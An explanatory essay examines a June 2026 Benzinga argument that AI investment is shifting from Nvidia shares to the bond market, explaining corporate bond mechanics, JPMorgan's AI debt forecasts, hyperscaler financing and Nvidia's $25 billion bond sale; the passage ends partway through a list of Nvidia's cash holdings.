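# The June 2026 argument that the AI trade was moving from Nvidia to the bond market

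## What Benzinga argued and how corporate bonds work

The financial news site Benzinga published Surbhi Jain's short article *AI Trade Is Moving From Nvidia To The Bond Market* on 18 June 2026. Jain argued that AI infrastructure had become too expensive for companies to pay for out of cash, so the next phase of the AI boom might belong to whoever finances that infrastructure. The "AI trade" means buying the investments that seem likely to gain most from spending on AI. Until 2026 those were mostly shares in chipmakers and big technology companies. The best known was Nvidia, whose processors fill the data centers of the hyperscalers, the largest cloud-computing companies (Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and, in most counts, Oracle).

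Jain based the argument on four pieces of news. Three days earlier, Nvidia had sold $25 billion of bonds and drawn about $85 billion of orders. *Nvidia raises over €21.5bn in first bond sale since 2021* (Mealha, 2026) reported the same figures. JPMorgan had forecast $5.5 trillion of AI spending through 2030, with $4.1 trillion financed by debt. Fortune (2026) covered the forecast a week later. Oracle planned to raise roughly $40 billion, and Meta had "explored financing options".

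The Oracle and Meta items support the argument less than they appear to. Half of Oracle's total was a $20 billion sale of new shares, according to Reuters' *Oracle's AI spending blows past estimates, raising worries over growing debt* (2026), so only the other half could be borrowing. For Meta, Bloomberg's *Meta Taps Morgan Stanley, JPMorgan for New Data Center Deal* (2026) described a roughly $13 billion package, mostly debt, for a site in El Paso, Texas. But a month later, The Manila Times' *Meta weighs big equity raising to finance AI infrastructure* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that Meta was considering a very large share sale. Meta dismissed this as "pure speculation", according to the news site Parameter.

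### The four claims

The argument comes apart into four claims, and they don't stand or fall together.

1. AI has become too expensive to fund with cash alone.
2. Companies will borrow most of what they spend on it over the next several years.
3. Investors are therefore being pointed away from semiconductors and toward the bond market.
4. The next winners may include the banks that arrange the financing (JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley) and private-capital firms that can lend outside the banks and the public bond market (Apollo, Blackstone, Blue Owl).

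Jain hedged most of this. The answer "may be simple", the $4.1 trillion "could ultimately" come from debt, and the banks "could play a growing role". But in the headline the AI trade *is* moving, and a sentence in the body is nearly as firm, with the financing question "increasingly pointing investors away from semiconductors". Jain therefore made the claim about investors' behavior most firmly but gave it the least support. The article has no figures on money entering or leaving any fund, no returns on AI companies' bonds, no estimate of how likely any borrower is to default, and no quotes from investors who had made the switch.

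The claim about investors also doesn't follow from the claims about borrowing, because the buyers of the new bonds need not be people who used to hold Nvidia. The two markets have rather different owners. *Raising Bond Capital in Segmented Markets* (Siani, 2022) puts individual investors' share of US equities at 32% and their share of corporate bonds at under 7%. Companies could sell trillions of dollars of bonds to insurers and pension funds without anyone selling chip stocks.

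Although the article argued that the AI trade was moving to the bond market, the six companies Jain picked out as possible beneficiaries all appear with their stock-market tickers. Benzinga filed the piece under "Long Ideas" and "Trading Ideas" ("long" means a bet that a price will rise). A reader who acted on the list would have moved from one set of shares to another without buying a bond. This matters to the argument because a bank that arranges a bond sale collects its fee at the start, while the people who buy the bonds carry the risk for as long as they hold them. JPMorgan, the first company on the list, also produced the debt forecast.

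### How a corporate bond works

A shareholder owns part of a company, while a bondholder has lent it money. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the market regulator, explains in *What Are Corporate Bonds?* that a company has a legal duty to pay its bondholders on time but no similar duty to pay dividends to shareholders. It adds that bondholders receive only their interest and principal, however well the company does.

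Lenders to an AI company give up nearly all of the upside in exchange for a stronger claim on its assets if it fails. For example, an invented data center builder, Northfield, might borrow for ten years by selling bonds with a face value of $1,000 each and a coupon, or fixed yearly interest rate, of 5.5%. A buyer pays $1,000, receives $55 a year (normally in two payments of $27.50) and gets the $1,000 back at the end. If someone else puts $1,000 into Northfield's shares and the shares triple, that person has $3,000, while the bondholder still has $55 a year and the same $1,000 to come. If Northfield goes bankrupt, the bondholder has a claim on whatever the company still owns ahead of the shareholder. Where Northfield has pledged a particular building as security for a bond, the holders of that bond can seize the building.

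**Yield.** The bondholder doesn't have to wait ten years for repayment, because they can sell the bond to another investor at a price that changes daily. The coupon stays at $55 whatever the price. Someone who buys the bond for $900 soon after it is issued gets the same $55 a year, plus a $100 gain when Northfield repays the full $1,000. Together, these give a return of about 6.9% a year, which is the bond's yield to maturity, usually just called its "yield". Price and yield always move in opposite directions, so when AI companies' bond yields rise, people who already own those bonds lose money on paper.

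If the US government pays 4.5% to borrow for ten years, lenders can earn that much with almost no risk of default. Northfield pays 5.5%, and the extra percentage point, called the **spread**, compensates lenders for the added risk. Bond traders measure spreads in **basis points**, or hundredths of a percentage point, so Northfield's spread is 100 basis points, or $10 a year on the $1,000 bond. In May 2026, the bond manager PIMCO measured the hyperscalers' borrowing costs the same way, comparing each company's ten-year and thirty-year bonds with government bonds of the same length.

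Whether $10 a year is enough depends on how likely Northfield is to stop paying. Credit-rating agencies publish opinions on that likelihood, using a scale that runs down from AAA. Bonds rated BBB or higher are investment grade. Lower-rated bonds are called high-yield bonds or, as the SEC's *What Are High-yield Corporate Bonds?* notes, "junk bonds".

Companies with the highest ratings have rarely defaulted. S&P Global, the parent of one of the main agencies, reports that 0.34% of companies with an AAA rating defaulted within five years. Sheridan (2026), using the same agency's default studies, gives 0.41% for A- and 2.31% for BBB-, the lowest investment-grade rating. No company with an investment-grade rating defaulted in 2025, but ratings can go out of date quickly, and one of that year's defaulters had been rated investment grade a year earlier.

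Suppose Northfield is rated BBB-. At the historical average rate of 2.31%, about 23 of 1,000 such bonds would default within five years. If each defaulted bond were worth 20 cents on the dollar, the average loss across all 1,000 would be about $18 per bond, against $50 of spread collected over the same five years. The remaining $32 pays lenders for the risk that defaults cluster in a bad year and for the difficulty of selling a bond when few people want one. The 2.31% is also an average across industries and decades, so it may be a poor guide to companies that have all borrowed for the same purpose at about the same time.

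When investors lose money on a bond, the cause is usually something other than default. Bond prices also fall when yields rise, and duration measures how far a bond's price moves when yields change. FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, explains in *Brush Up on Bonds* that a one-percentage-point rise in interest rates cuts a bond's price by a percentage roughly equal to its duration. Duration is higher for bonds with longer maturities or lower coupons.

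Northfield's ten-year bond has a duration of about 7.6. If its yield rises from 5.5% to 6.5% just after the sale, the rule of thumb puts the price 7.6% lower, at $924. The exact price is $927, because the rule gets slightly less accurate as the change in yield gets bigger. The drop is more than a year's interest, even though Northfield has missed no payments. An owner who holds the bond to maturity still gets every dollar Northfield promised, but a fund that has to sell, or that reports its value daily, takes the loss.

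A lender who is nervous about Northfield can buy protection through a **credit default swap**. The buyer pays a regular premium, and the seller pays out if the borrower defaults, as Bomfim (2022) explains in *Credit Default Swaps*, a Federal Reserve staff paper. At a price of 100 basis points, protection on $1,000 of Northfield's debt costs $2.50 a quarter. If Northfield defaults and its bonds are then worth 20 cents on the dollar, the seller owes $800. Real contracts are far larger. Bomfim's example covers $100 million of debt at 40 basis points, which costs $100,000 a quarter.

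Journalists quote the price of these swaps as a gauge of how worried investors are about a company. That's reasonable, but Bomfim notes that the price reflects both investors' view of the risk and their willingness to bear it. If the cost of protecting a hyperscaler's debt jumps, investors may think default has become more likely, or fewer of them may want to sell protection at the old price.

A **new-issue concession** is the extra yield a company offers to get investors to buy its new debt instead of bonds already on the market. If Northfield's older bonds of similar length were yielding 5.4% on the day it sold the new bond at 5.5%, the concession was a tenth of a percentage point. Bloomberg's *Euro Bond Buyers Reaping Rewards as Companies Pay Up to Sell* (2018) reports that Deutsche Telekom and Volkswagen Bank both offered more than 20 basis points. A concession can give the buyer a quick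 profit. If the new bond's yield settles at 5.4% once trading starts, the $1,000 bond is worth about $1,008.

In Siani's data on US corporate bonds, the concession ("issuance premium" in the paper) averaged 8 basis points, but it rose to 30 in the Covid crisis and 55 in the 2008–09 financial crisis. So a rising concession is a fairly direct sign that investors are becoming less willing to buy.

The order book, the total of investors' bids before the final price, is much less direct. Siani's example is the retailer Nordstrom, which had closed all its stores because of the pandemic when it sought to borrow $600 million in April 2020. It received $6 billion of orders, but had to pay 8.75%, its highest bond yield since before the 2008 crisis. Short-term investors took 40% of the bond, double their usual share, and within a day the spread fell by more than 100 basis points. Investors had placed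 so many orders because the bond was cheap, even though the company was in real trouble. The $85 billion of orders that Jain cited as a sign of appetite for AI debt is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what Nvidia paid to attract it.

### Two things called "the bond market"

Jain used "the bond market" to mean lending to companies that build AI. This lending can be called AI credit, meaning bonds and loans whose repayment depends on companies or projects building AI infrastructure. Much financial journalism uses "the bond market" to mean the market in Treasuries, which are US government bonds. Neither usage is wrong, since the bond market includes both corporate bonds and Treasuries, but the two are easy to confuse in a story about AI.

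The Daily Brit's *Why the bond market suddenly matters more than Nvidia*, from May 2026, has a headline similar to Jain's but an unrelated argument. Nigel Green, head of the financial advisory firm deVere, warned that if the yield on ten-year Treasuries kept moving toward 5%, investors would stop paying 30, 40 or 50 times earnings for growth shares. His warning was about Treasury yields and gave no reason to lend money to Oracle. In August, in Reuters' *Bond market may be pricing AI productivity gains as yields rise* (2026), Jacob Manoukian of JPMorgan Private Bank suggested more optimistically that the same rise in long-term Treasury yields meant investors were starting to expect an AI-driven boom in productivity.

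The two markets affect each other. Every company's borrowing cost is based on Treasury yields, and companies that borrow heavily for AI compete with the government for the same savings. It is debatable how much that competition had pushed up Treasury yields by mid-2026. PIMCO attributed most of the rise up to late May to changing expectations about interest rates, and thought the pressure from AI borrowing was more likely to build slowly.

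Northfield's bond shows why the distinction matters. Its 5.5% yield was 4.5% from Treasuries plus a spread of one point. Three things could then happen:

- Treasury yields rise to 5.5% and the spread stays put. The bond falls to $927, though nobody has changed their mind about Northfield.
- Treasury yields stay put and the spread doubles to two points. The bond again falls to $927, this time because investors trust Northfield less.
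- Treasury yields fall to 4% and the spread widens to one and a half points. The bond's yield is still 5.5% and its price doesn't move, while somebody who bought a new ten-year Treasury for $1,000 is now $41 ahead.

In the last case a headline saying that bonds have rallied would be true, and AI credit would still have got worse.

Something close to that happened in October 2026. As AI shares fell, MarketWatch's *Traders pile into bonds and defensive stocks* (2026) reported that money was moving out of technology and into "bonds", meaning government bonds. On the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, 鲍's *AI“跌倒”，美债“吃饱”！全球“资本争夺战”，市场给出答案* reported that the ten-year Treasury yield fell below 5% for the first time in a month, while a gauge of Meta's credit risk rose to a record and corporate bond spreads widened around the world. Another Wallstreetcn report, 龙's *10年期收益率单周骤降17基点！AI交易动荡重燃美债避险属性*,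 said the Treasury yield fell by about 17 basis points in a week as bonds of CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing power, kept losing value.

John Briggs, a strategist at the investment firm Natixis whom 龙 quoted, suggested that investors become less willing to buy new AI bonds when the ones they already own lose value. Less new AI debt then reaches the market for a while, and more money goes into long-term Treasuries instead. By his account, the October buyers were moving from Nvidia to "the bond market" partly because they had become less willing to buy the kind of bonds Jain had in mind.

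## The case that AI's next phase belongs to lenders

Jain's figures came from a June 2026 report by JPMorgan strategists led by Tarek Hamid, which projected $5.5 trillion of worldwide AI spending through 2030, with $4.1 trillion of it borrowed. The team counted more than $300 billion of bonds that companies had sold for AI and data centers since November, Coinlive reported.

The same JPMorgan team had forecast $5.1 trillion of spending in November 2025. It expected about $1.5 trillion of that to come from investment-grade bonds, according to Bloomberg's *AI’s $5 Trillion Cost Needs Every Debt Market, JPMorgan Says* (2025). By June it expected more than $2.1 trillion from that market, according to Estrada (2026), in *What bubble?*. In seven months the spending forecast rose by $400 billion and the investment-grade bond forecast by about $600 billion, so lenders were expected to fund a larger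 share of the total.

### How a 75% debt share fits with 85% loans

The $4.1 trillion is about 75% of $5.5 trillion, but Estrada reports that AI loans cover more than 85% of a project's cost on average, and sometimes more than 90%. Both figures can be correct because the 85% applies only to projects that borrow.

J.P. Morgan divides AI borrowing into corporate debt and project debt. A company can spend the money it raises through corporate debt on anything, and repays it from its general earnings. It repays project debt from the income of one data center, and lenders size the loan based on that income. A loan-to-cost ratio only makes sense for project debt.

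Suppose, for simplicity, that the $4.1 trillion consists of $2.1 trillion of corporate bonds and $2 trillion of project loans that each cover exactly 85% of construction costs. The loans would support about $2.35 trillion of construction, with the owners putting in the other $350 billion. Of the remaining $3.15 trillion of the $5.5 trillion in spending, corporate bonds would fund $2.1 trillion, and cash or new shares would fund about $1.05 trillion. Together, the owners' contributions and the cash or new shares come to about $1.4 trillion that would not be borrowed.

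A loan for 85% of a building's cost leaves the lender with a cushion of only 15%, but lenders may think the building is worth much more than it cost. In a JPMorgan example that Estrada relays, a company invests $15 million per megawatt of capacity and its market value rises by $25 million. A loan for 85% of the cost would be $12.75 million, or 51% of the $25 million. That's a comfortable ratio if the $25 million is real, but it is stock-market value, which a lender can't seize. If AI shares fell far enough, the lender would be back to relying on the 15%.

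### The gap between spending and cash

JPMorgan expects the hyperscalers' capital expenditure, their spending on long-lived assets such as data centers and chips, to be about $650 billion in 2026 and over $1.1 trillion in 2027. It expects their operating cash flow, the cash their businesses bring in before that spending, to be just over $900 billion by 2027. That would leave them about $200 billion short in 2027.

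A bond investor reaches the same conclusion. In *Who pays for the AI revolution?*, Brill (2026) expects the hyperscalers' free cash flow (operating cash flow minus capital expenditure) to bottom out at about minus $200 billion in 2027. Brill runs North American investment-grade credit at the fund manager Invesco, which may own these companies' bonds.

Free cash flow doesn't subtract dividends or buybacks (a company's purchases of its own shares). If the hyperscalers paid their shareholders $50 billion in 2027, for example, they would need $250 billion from savings or outside financing. They would also have to repay or refinance any bonds that came due. A board can suspend buybacks fairly easily, but shareholders see a dividend cut as a sign of trouble, so some of this extra need is hard to avoid.

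Amazon's capital spending already exceeds the cash its operations bring in. Its free cash flow was minus $42.4 billion over the year to September 2026, according to 冀 (2026), in *当科技巨头成为“影子银行*. Amazon expects to spend $220 billion on capital projects in 2026, and analysts generally expect more than $300 billion in 2027. Microsoft planned to spend roughly $190 billion in 2026, 61% more than the year before, according to Estrada (2026), in *AI spending boom accelerates as Big Tech pours trillions into infrastructure*. Brill says Microsoft was nevertheless the only big hyperscaler that hadn't issued debt that year.

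Jain's first claim, that cash alone no longer covers the cost, is right for some hyperscalers already and for the group as a whole from 2027. The second claim, that companies will borrow most of what they spend, doesn't follow. A $200 billion shortfall is 18% of $1.1 trillion, whereas JPMorgan forecasts that companies will borrow 75%.

Brill also expects borrowing needs to start falling in 2028 and free cash flow to turn positive again by 2029. Even if the shortfall stayed at $200 billion a year for three years, which is worse than Brill expects, it would total $600 billion, or about 15% of the $4.1 trillion.

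Companies without a hyperscaler's income, such as data center developers and neoclouds (newer companies, like CoreWeave, that rent out AI computing power), borrow some of the rest. When a hyperscaler rents a building instead of constructing it, the landlord does the borrowing. But the forecast may not leave room for enough spending by these companies to account for all the remaining debt. If the hyperscalers kept spending at their 2027 rate, they alone would spend about $5 trillion between 2026 and 2030, though some of that would go to warehouses and other things unrelated to AI.

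Another part of the borrowing is by choice. JPMorgan's analysts think companies are borrowing while terms are good and leaving themselves room to pay the debt down later, Estrada reports. Even a company with plenty of cash may prefer to borrow. The total may also count some buildings twice, if it includes both a construction loan and the bond that later replaces it. JPMorgan's published figures don't show how much each of these contributes. The $4.1 trillion is best read as a forecast of how much companies will choose to borrow, which is far more than the cash the hyperscalers will lack.

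Hyperscalers can probably afford their borrowing. By Brill's figures, their debt has risen by $365 billion since the end of 2024, while their yearly earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortization have risen by $323 billion. But that earnings measure makes companies that buy a lot of chips look more profitable than they are, because it excludes the cost of chips wearing out or going out of date.

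### Why the spending totals differ

JPMorgan's $5.5 trillion is one of several totals in circulation, and they don't measure the same thing.

- Goldman Sachs' *Private Markets Are Expected to Have a Growing Role* (2026) gives $5.3 trillion, but for the hyperscalers alone and with 2025 included. Goldman's figure had been $4.5 trillion before the companies' first-quarter results.
- S&P expects more than $7 trillion over the same years, according to 冀. It counts SpaceX, the rocket company, as a sixth big cloud company.
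- J.P. Morgan Asset Management's *Can credit markets absorb the AI buildout*, from August 2026, has roughly $5 trillion through 2030, including data center developers and investment in semiconductors.

JPMorgan has published two figures for hyperscalers' capital expenditure in 2026, $650 billion in its midyear outlook and $697 billion in its guide to AI financing. One round of quarterly results can move a forecast by $800 billion, so the difference between $5.1 trillion and $5.5 trillion means little. All of the totals are far above the companies' 2025 spending, which is enough for Jain's argument.

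### The borrowers

Oracle, with its $40 billion plan, fits the first claim well. Brill counts $25 billion of Oracle bonds in 2026.

Meta is a better illustration of the second claim, because it has borrowed both in its own name and through a separate entity. It sold $30 billion of ordinary corporate bonds in October 2025, and Brill counts another $25 billion in 2026. In the same month as the 2025 sale, Meta announced a different arrangement for Hyperion, a data center campus in Louisiana that was to cost about $27 billion:

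1. Meta and funds run by Blue Owl set up a joint venture to own the campus. Blue Owl's funds took 80% and Meta kept 20%.
2. Investors, with PIMCO the largest among them, lent the money for construction by buying bonds tied to the venture. Morgan Stanley arranged the sale.
3. Meta agreed to rent the campus once it was finished. The first lease lasts only four years, and Meta can extend it.
4. The rent pays the bondholders' interest and gradually repays their principal. Blue Owl's funds and Meta, as owners, get what is left.
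5. If Meta leaves during the first 16 years and the campus has lost too much value, Meta has to pay the venture compensation, up to a cap. This promise is called a residual value guarantee.

Meta doesn't control the venture for accounting purposes, so the bonds don't appear among Meta's debts. The bondholders still depend on Meta, first for rent and then for the guarantee. Meta can use the campus and is free to leave it, and it pays for that freedom through a higher interest rate than its own bonds would carry. Meta's El Paso package also financed a single site.

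*The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes the Federal Reserve's November 2026 stability report, which found more than $1 trillion of leases that seven big technology companies had signed but not yet started, and more than $2 trillion of purchase commitments and residual value guarantees. This $3 trillion is the most the companies could ever owe, with no discount for payments many years away, so it would be wrong to add it to their debt. *How to Read an AI Headline* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) rebuilt the figure from company filings and found that it was mostly the companies' own leases and orders, with guarantees for other companies making up about 4%. But a developer can borrow from a bank against a signed lease, so the trillion dollars of future leases is a fair indication of how much developers have yet to borrow.

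Companies with investment-grade ratings sold $175 billion of bonds in June 2026 up to the 26th, 60% more than a year earlier and a record for any June, according to Farran (2026), in *AI Is Taking Over The Bond Market Too*. SpaceX and Nvidia each sold $25 billion, together more than a quarter of the total. In October Bloomberg expected US investment-grade bond sales to reach a record $1.76 trillion in 2026, slightly above the $1.75 trillion of 2020, as reported by 정 (2026), in *AI 투자에 美 회사채 발행 역대 최대...올해 1.76조 달러*. The mix of borrowers changed much more. Debt for advanced computing rose from less than 6% of investment-grade borrowing by nonfinancial companies in 2023 to about 31% in 2026, according to Federal Reserve figures cited in Lichtenberg.

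### Alphabet's share issue

Alphabet raised roughly $85 billion by issuing shares. By Brill's count, it also sold about $80 billion of bonds in 2026, $45 billion of them in dollars and the rest in foreign currencies. Alphabet is one of the strongest borrowers in the world and could have borrowed more, yet it raised at least as much from shares as from that year's bonds. Together with Oracle's sale of new shares, this makes it hard to argue that a company short of cash has to borrow.

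Alphabet's share issue weakens JPMorgan's forecast less, because the forecast already leaves $1.4 trillion for cash and new shares. The issue would use up about 6% of that. New shares can also lead to more borrowing later, because lenders are more willing to lend to a company that has more shareholders' money to absorb losses. But if several hyperscalers followed Alphabet, JPMorgan would have to lower its forecast of the share of funding that comes from debt.

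Jain's fourth claim, about the banks, is hardly weakened, because banks also earn fees for selling shares, usually at a higher percentage than for investment-grade bonds.

### How arrangers and private lenders make money

Northfield, the invented data center builder, hires banks to underwrite its bonds. The banks buy the bonds from Northfield at a small discount and immediately resell them to investors such as pension funds. At a discount of 0.5%, a bank pays Northfield $995 for each bond, sells it for $1,000 and keeps $5. On a $25 billion sale, the banks would share $125 million.

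If Northfield's yield rises by a point the following week, the bond falls to $927. The investor has lost $73 on paper, but the bank still has its $5. So the fourth claim could be right even if the third were wrong and AI bonds turned out to be a poor investment. The banks need companies to keep selling bonds, whether or not the old ones do well, at least until investors have lost enough to stop buying.

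In June 2026, for example, the data center developer Hut 8 sold $4.25 billion of bonds to build a site called Beacon Point in Texas, with J.P. Morgan as the lead bank. The debt covered 95% of the cost, which J.P. Morgan calls a record for a bond of this kind, so only about $220 million had to come from other sources. A tenant with a high investment-grade rating had leased the whole site for 15 years and agreed to pay the running costs. Investors accepted a spread of 165 basis points. They were relying much more on the tenant than on Hut 8, and they will bear the loss if they have misjudged the tenant.

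Banks do take some risk. An underwriter that can't resell a deal at the agreed price is left holding the debt. Banks also make loans themselves. J.P. Morgan, for example, was the sole underwriter of $9.6 billion of construction loans for the Stargate data center campus in Abilene, Texas. According to Lichtenberg, the Federal Reserve puts the largest US banks' exposure to big technology companies, data center developers, private credit funds, utilities and related entities at close to $1 trillion. Much of that exposure has nothing to do with AI, but it means the banks would bear some of the losses if the buildout went wrong.

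The fees are also modest relative to the size of the banks. A 0.5% fee on $4.1 trillion of debt would produce about $20 billion over five years, or $4 billion a year, for all arrangers combined. Fees on riskier debt are higher, so the true figure might be double that or more. JPMorgan alone earned a profit of more than $50 billion in 2025. Arranging AI debt is a good business for a big bank, but the bank would have to do a lot of it to change the value of its shares.

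Private lenders such as Apollo, Blackstone and Blue Owl have more to gain relative to their size. When a firm lends its own money, or that of an insurance company it owns, it keeps the interest and bears the losses. It also lends money that pension funds and other clients have put into its funds, charging them a fee and passing on most of the interest. If a $10 billion fund lends at 9%, for example, borrowers pay it $900 million a year, and a 1% management fee gives the firm $100 million of that, often with a share of the profits on top. If some of the loans go bad, the clients take the loss and the firm still collects its management fee, though it will have trouble raising the next fund.

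One reason borrowers will need these firms, according to Goldman Sachs, is that many bond funds limit how much of any one company's debt they can hold. Goldman's chief credit strategist, Amanda Lynam, expects those limits to matter more as the same few companies keep borrowing. Private infrastructure funds had almost $400 billion uninvested in September 2025, and private real estate funds had $600 billion. But they can't spend all of it on data centers, and they often buy assets instead of lending against them, as Blue Owl's did in Louisiana.

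JPMorgan was less sure about private lenders in June than Jain was. In November it had suggested that private credit and governments could help fill a $1.4 trillion gap left by the public markets, but in its midyear outlook it expected "alternative channels" to stay relatively small, at least in 2026. The forecast Jain relied on therefore supports the case for the banks on the list more than the case for Apollo, Blackstone and Blue Owl.

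### JPMorgan's interest in the forecast

JPMorgan sells the kind of financing it forecasts. It led the Hut 8 sale, lent to Stargate and was the lead bank on CoreWeave's $5.25 billion fundraising in April 2026. A client who reads that $4.1 trillion of debt is coming may decide to borrow before the market gets crowded, which could bring JPMorgan more business. Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley have the same interest, so their agreement adds little independent support for the forecast.

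In June JPMorgan expected hyperscalers to sell $150 billion of bonds in the US and the equivalent of $100 billion abroad in 2026. Brill's company figures, published on 30 November, add up to $158 billion in dollars and about $71 billion in other currencies. JPMorgan was close on the first number and somewhat high on the second, a respectable result that gives no sign that the bank exaggerated the market's size to win business. But the year was nearly half over when JPMorgan made this forecast, and forecasting 2030 is much harder.

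Other estimates for 2026 range from under $250 billion to almost $700 billion, mainly because they cover different borrowers and kinds of debt. According to EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026), the Federal Reserve counts public bonds and securities sold to large institutions under Rule 144A, but leaves out other private placements. Even the largest figure below therefore excludes some private lending.

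| Source | What it counts | 2026 amount |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan, June, in Estrada | Hyperscalers' bonds, US and abroad | $250 billion |
| J.P. Morgan Asset Management, August | Five hyperscalers' bonds | $279 billion |
| EconoTimes, November | Investment-grade AI bonds | About $368 billion |
| S&P, in 冀, November | Leading cloud companies' bonds | Over $400 billion |
| Morgan Stanley, June, in Farran | AI-related borrowing worldwide | Nearly $570 billion |
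| Federal Reserve, in Lichtenberg | Debt for advanced computing, by October | Over $680 billion |

Spread evenly over five years, $4.1 trillion is $820 billion a year. The 2026 pace was already approaching that figure on the Federal Reserve's broad measure, but was less than half of it on the narrower measures.

### Borrowing in 2027

The latest forecasts are that the biggest technology companies will sell fewer ordinary bonds in 2027. Citi expects their dollar bond sales to fall by more than 10% and Barclays expects a 12.3% drop, according to 中财网's *AI巨头2027年大幅减发美债 债券投资者迎来重要转机* (2026). Bank of America, which also counts loans and short-term debt, expects a fall of nearly 20%. In August, J.P. Morgan Asset Management forecast that hyperscalers would sell $220 billion to $300 billion of bonds in 2027, a range that allowed for a small rise as well as a fall.

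Goldman expects US companies of all kinds to sell a record $2.4 trillion of investment-grade bonds in 2027 and gives AI as the main reason, according to 金融界's *高盛预计2027年全球信用债供应创新高 美国投资级发行2.4万亿美元* (2026). The forecasts are compatible if other companies, including utilities and data center owners, borrow more while the hyperscalers borrow a little less. Goldman's total includes bonds that replace old ones, and without those it expects $1.15 trillion.

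Hyperscalers could sell fewer ordinary bonds without borrowing less, because they are trying other kinds of debt. In early December Amazon sold $13 billion of convertible bonds, which usually pay less interest because investors can exchange them for shares. It had also announced a financing arrangement of up to $80 billion, secured by the hardware it buys, according to 冀. If more companies do this, the banks that design such deals and the private firms that lend against chips and buildings could have a better 2027 than the bond forecasts suggest.

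## What Nvidia's $25 billion bond does and does not show

Nvidia's bond sale was the most surprising of the four news items behind Jain's article. Oracle and Meta needed money to build data centers, but Nvidia was taking in far more cash than it spent on buildings and equipment. Jain took the sale as a sign that AI's funding needs had outgrown even the richest company's cash.

### The sale on 15 June

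Nvidia sold the debt in seven parts on Monday, 15 June 2026. All of it is unsecured, which means that no particular asset backs it. Nvidia's *Pricing Term Sheet* (2026) gives these terms:

| Due in June | Amount | Coupon | Yield at sale | Spread (basis points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | $3.5 billion | 4.250% | 4.273% | 20 |
| 2029 | $3.5 billion | 4.350% | 4.367% | 25 |
| 2031 | $4.0 billion | 4.500% | 4.543% | 35 |
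| 2033 | $3.5 billion | 4.750% | 4.776% | 45 |
| 2036 | $4.0 billion | 4.950% | 4.973% | 50 |
| 2046 | $3.0 billion | 5.550% | 5.581% | 60 |
| 2056 | $3.5 billion | 5.625% | 5.628% | 65 |

Nvidia will pay about $1.2 billion a year in interest, roughly what it was earning in operating profit every two days. Most of that interest reflects the level of Treasury yields. The spread over Treasuries averages about 43 basis points, so Nvidia pays only about $106 million a year more than the US government would on the same debt. The term sheet lists expected ratings of Aa1 from Moody's, one step below the top, and AA from S&P, two steps below.

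Nvidia first sought $20 billion, according to Reuters' *Nvidia to raise $25 billion in first corporate bond sale* (2026). The sale came as a surprise because the company had said little beforehand and held no calls with investors, but orders, mostly from US investors, still reached $85 billion. That demand let Nvidia borrow more at a lower interest rate. The spread on the 30-year part fell by 25 basis points during the day, which saves the company almost $9 million a year until 2056. TechRepublic's *Nvidia Eyes $20B Debt Sale as AI Cash Flow Soars* (2026) describes the $85 billion as a peak, so some investors may have dropped out as the spread fell.

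Nordstrom drew orders for ten times what it wanted to borrow in 2020, but it paid 8.75%. Nvidia drew orders for 3.4 times what it sold while paying half a percentage point over Treasuries on its ten-year bonds, so investors weren't simply chasing a high yield. But Nvidia's credit ratings are near the top of the scale. Hut 8, which borrowed for a single data center the same month as Nvidia, paid a spread of 1.65 percentage points. Investors could be eager to lend to Nvidia and still be wary of most other AI borrowers.

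The term sheet also shows how much the banks earned for arranging the bond. Investors paid $24.964 billion and Nvidia received $24.917 billion before its own expenses, which leaves about $47 million for the banks, or 0.19% of the deal. That is well below the 0.5% in the Northfield example. The three lead banks were Goldman Sachs, J.P. Morgan and Morgan Stanley, the same three Jain named as possible winners.

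### The "if even Nvidia" inference

The argument in Benzinga has three steps:

1. Nvidia is "hardly a company struggling for cash".
2. It borrowed $25 billion anyway.
3. The likely reason is that AI "is becoming too expensive to fund with cash alone".

The first step of the argument counts against the third. If the richest family on a street takes out a mortgage, houses there may now cost more than anyone has saved, or the family may have had enough cash but chosen to borrow at a low rate and use its money for other plans. The richer the family is, the more likely the second explanation becomes.

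Nvidia is also mainly a seller of AI infrastructure. Much of what the hyperscalers spend on data centers becomes Nvidia's revenue, so this spending adds to Nvidia's cash while reducing theirs. Axios, as cited by TechRepublic, similarly noted that Nvidia isn't in the same capital-spending category as the companies building huge data centers.

The inference holds only if Nvidia needed the $25 billion to pay for AI. Its stated reasons for borrowing and its accounts are both relevant to whether it did.

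### Why Nvidia said it was borrowing

The term sheet says the money is for general corporate purposes, including repaying and refinancing older bonds. That phrase covers almost anything, so it neither supports Jain nor contradicts the argument.

Refinancing can explain only a small part of the sale. Nvidia had $8.5 billion of older bonds, and its quarterly filing for the period to 26 July (Nvidia, 2026) shows that only $1 billion of them came due in 2026. The next bond, for $1.25 billion, matures in 2028 and has a coupon of 1.55%. Paying it off early with new debt at 4.25% would nearly triple the interest, so Nvidia had good reason not to do so.

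One of Reuters' sources said the main reason for the sale was to establish a liquid benchmark for Nvidia's cost of credit, more than to fund capital expenditure. A liquid benchmark is a set of bonds that trade often enough for their yields to show what investors would currently charge the company. Nvidia's older bonds were poorly suited to this because they ranged in size from $500 million to $2 billion, and none matured between 2031 and 2040. The new bonds are $3 billion to $4 billion each and include some due in 2033 and 2036, which fill that gap.

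Reuters also reported that Nvidia, in contrast with the hyperscalers, capped the sale at $25 billion to keep its spreads low. Nvidia turned away about $60 billion of the $85 billion in orders. Orders shrink when the price gets worse for investors, so it couldn't have borrowed the full $85 billion on the same terms. But a company that badly needed money would probably have accepted a higher spread to borrow more.

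These reports come from anonymous people who knew about the deal, and anyone involved in selling a bond would rather describe it as a choice than as a necessity. The sizes and maturities of the new bonds fit the benchmark explanation, but they would also fit a company that simply wanted $25 billion and spread its repayments over thirty years. Nvidia's financial statements are a better test of whether it needed the money.

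### Nvidia's cash in June

Reuters gave Nvidia's cash as $13.24 billion at the end of April. Next to a $25 billion bond that looks thin, but it leaves out most of what Nvidia could have spent. Nvidia (2026) reported its holdings on 26 April in separate lines:

- $13.2 billion of cash and cash equivalents, such as bank deposits and money market funds.
- $37.1 billion of marketable debt securities, which are bonds that Nvidia holds as an investor and can sell quickly.
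- $30.2 billion of shares in listed companies.

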